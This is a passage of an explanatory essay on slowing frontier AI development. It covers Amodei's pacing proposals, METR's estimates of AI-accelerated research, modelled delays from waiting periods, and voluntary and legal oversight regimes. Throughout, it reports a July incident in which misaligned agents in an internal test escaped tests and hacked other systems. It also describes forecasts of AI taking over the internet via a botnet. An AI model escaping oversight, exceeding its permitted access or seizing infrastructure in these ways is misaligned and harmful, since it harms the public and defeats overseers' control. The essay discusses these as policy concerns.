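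The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

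According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in a June report that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause.

### Amodei's forecast and his three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei argued that a group of agents as misaligned as the ones in that attack, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage.

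He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to remove. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Counting from September 2026, the danger would fall between March and September 2027.

Amodei sees unreleased models, but his forecast is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. He also describes something less than an irreversible loss of control. A botnet of home computers and office servers could do enormous harm, but few of those machines could run a leading model, so the agents would still depend on data centres that people could find. People would probably survive such an attack and still be able to act, although they would have to make repairs without a working internet.

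Veiga (2026) points out in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that there is no consensus on how likely such scenarios are, and President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development. Paul Christiano was more alarmed than Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano has long argued that people can learn what they need from weaker systems, but he now doubts they will have enough time to do so.

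Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which needn't happen in order:

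1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models are trained as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
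3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depend on people Amodei doesn't control.

### How much AI changes during a repair

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, in November 2026. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for the same length of time, twenty months, but the airliner did not become more capable while it was being repaired.

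If the length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. That is 6% in the nine days OpenAI needed to find every running copy of its main model's family, 25% in the five weeks it took to publish a full account of the attack, and 55% in the ten weeks between the agents' first shared notes in May and OpenAI's discovery of what they had done. A company that moves quickly can therefore finish an ordinary repair before its models change much. Research into why models behave as they do takes longer, and in a year the length would grow tenfold.

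The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could more than double or halve them.

The figure leaves out abilities that may matter more for repair. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to train judgement about which research direction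 to choose. Much of alignment research requires such judgement. If this gap persists, AI will speed up the work of making systems more capable before it speeds up the work of repairing them.

### Inside Anthropic

METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a repair that takes six months would have to work on models that would previously have taken a year to develop.

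The estimate is rough, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

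According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic's reason is sensible, but it shows a difficulty with inspecting companies in a race, since the facts outsiders most need to judge the danger may also be the ones that would help a rival.

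The inspection still revealed new information. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models rather than what it had observed.

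### Five principles for a law

Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
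3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The government would be able to slow the whole industry.

He also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases, under a well-defined procedure. This matters because the July attack began in an internal test, mostly with a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

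Amodei suggests slowing the industry by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research, or by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. He prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

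Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, favour caps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that nobody can yet assess these risks well enough to avoid contested judgement calls about which models to block. Choosing between caps and blocking raises the same question as the fifth condition for repair, which is whether a fix will hold for the next system. If regulators could answer that question, blocking unsafe models would be the better policy, since careful companies could go faster. A cap works even if they can't, but it also slows companies that have done the safety work.

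### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its own employees. It paused the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve, and limited the use of one model inside the company while it strengthened monitoring. It won't use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models during the first 14 days after training that model.

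Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He said he would postpone the training further if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related problems.

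OpenAI had taken a shorter break in August, pausing some development for two weeks after finding that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first such pause over safety. OpenAI's policy had committed it in advance to stopping at that threshold, and it kept that promise. But companies can also withdraw such promises. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the wording of a commitment to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

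### How much time the delays gain

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Its staff and models can keep looking for better methods and running smaller experiments during the delay, so the training that starts in January should benefit from six more weeks of discoveries. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the postponement.

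A waiting period gains more because it applies to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates and those of Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
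| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that during a wait, a company can continue its research with its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even a 60-day wait therefore gains far less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. In their results, the total delay is 2.6 times the length of a 14-day wait but only 2.1 times that of a 60-day wait. If the ratio doesn't rise again, each wait would have to last about six months or more to postpone superintelligence by one year.

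All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses the high uncertainty, and generously assumes that the 60–90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The mathematician Olle Häggström uses a simpler calculation and finds a longer delay, but reaches the same verdict. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes six more generations of models before people lose control, with no progress during each 14-day wait, for a total delay of 84 days. He compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

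The two-to-three-day figure measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. It doesn't count improvements in security and alignment, which Amodei gave as the reason for the delay. If 100 of the reassigned employees work on those problems for six weeks, they will do almost 12 person-years of work, which may be worth more than a few days' delay, depending on what they find. Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice, since companies would learn how to carry one out before a law made it longer.

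### What binds whom

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States required companies to slow AI development, though companies and governments had agreed to other measures.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The second layer is aimed at mistakes like OpenAI's in June, when staff received an alarm and let the agents continue. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

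The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

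| | Who is bound | Before a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Monitoring and audits | Fixing the problems found |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Some outside testing | Shared alerts |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Evaluation, limits on market access | Fines, limits on market access |
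| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours, fines |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Independent yearly audits from 2028 | Similar to California and New York |

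The European Union has the strongest general powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents from both companies had escaped from tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reports that some lawyers argue the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would leave the Commission no power over tests like the one in July.

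The American state laws work mainly by making companies write down their plans and report what goes wrong. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market. Faster reporting would also have done little in July, because OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' work and then told the public the next day. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has no effect until then.

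Audits might help more, since an auditor could have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents' reasoning during the test. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require audits of large developers. The requirement begins at the start of 2028. By then, at METR's rate, AI could complete tasks about 30 times as long as it could when the law was signed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

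Governments can move faster when they want to. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days and then restricted a release by OpenAI (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). According to Lawfare's analysis, officials used export controls, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. This gave officials power to act before a failure, but they used it on models that were reaching customers, whereas the agents in July did their damage before any model had to be released.

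Courts act even later. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but only if a court, a plaintiff and the company would all still exist after the harm. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation. He would also let states go further than any federal law in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

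### Whether the inspectors would be independent

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he trusts the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) takes up Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who sit inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, under threat of heavy fines, whereas an AI company's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation.

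Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Entry-level staff at Anthropic can earn around $400,000. If evaluators earned as much, the money would probably come from people invested in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expects their relationship with the company to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Another critic he cites, SE Gyges, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

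METR's record supports some of this. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it got free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic decided what it could publish. Two and a half people also can't watch a company with thousands of employees and far more agents. Still, METR said publicly that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, which a captured auditor would have been unlikely to do. METR had no power to make the company stop, however.

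Amodei's legislation would partly answer the objection by requiring embedded evaluators at every leading company. Karpf would reply that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which already does most of what they would require. He could also object that the accord left the companies' own practices as the main safeguard. On the day the companies signed it, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

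### Commercial motives

Anthropic's warnings have often coincided with its fundraising. It reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before it called for a slowdown in June. Amodei published his November essay eleven days after the shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the listing as the largest public offering on record. The share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

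A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages of training as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could settle the question much more reliably, and Amodei wants evaluators to check this sort of claim.

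Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei defends the company by arguing that its success lets it pull other companies towards safer practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes him asking recruits to do this but points out that Anthropic also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence.

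Anthropic's motives matter a great deal for voluntary measures, which last only as long as the company wants them to. They matter less for some of the other proposals, such as a compulsory waiting period, which would delay Anthropic's models whatever its reasons for suggesting one.

### Rivals who don't slow down

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He won't adopt the 60–90-day wait alone. Häggström thinks this refusal is indefensible, because a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

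One of StanislavKrym's readers defended Amodei with made-up odds. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% of the time if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make disaster more likely. The missing consideration is that stopping might persuade others to stop. If a general stop would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and one company's stopping has a chance q of causing it, stopping is better when

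0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8, or q > 57%.

That condition is demanding, but if rivals were nearly as safe as Anthropic, with a 75% chance of a good outcome, q would need to exceed only 25%. The case for staying in the race therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which the company is poorly placed to judge fairly.

Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the heads of rival companies OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that they supported the idea of pacing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had rejected it two days earlier. A shared rule would remove most of the risk of falling behind another American company, but it would not reduce the risk of falling behind companies in China.

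Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he wants an extra year or two. An American slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead, unless export controls on chips extended the lead or China slowed down too. He supports stricter controls and talks with China, and the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

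Lifland and his colleagues think people need many years, not one or two, and that no American lead could provide that much time. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would let American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. According to Axios, their plan for a delay until 2040 would also force companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.
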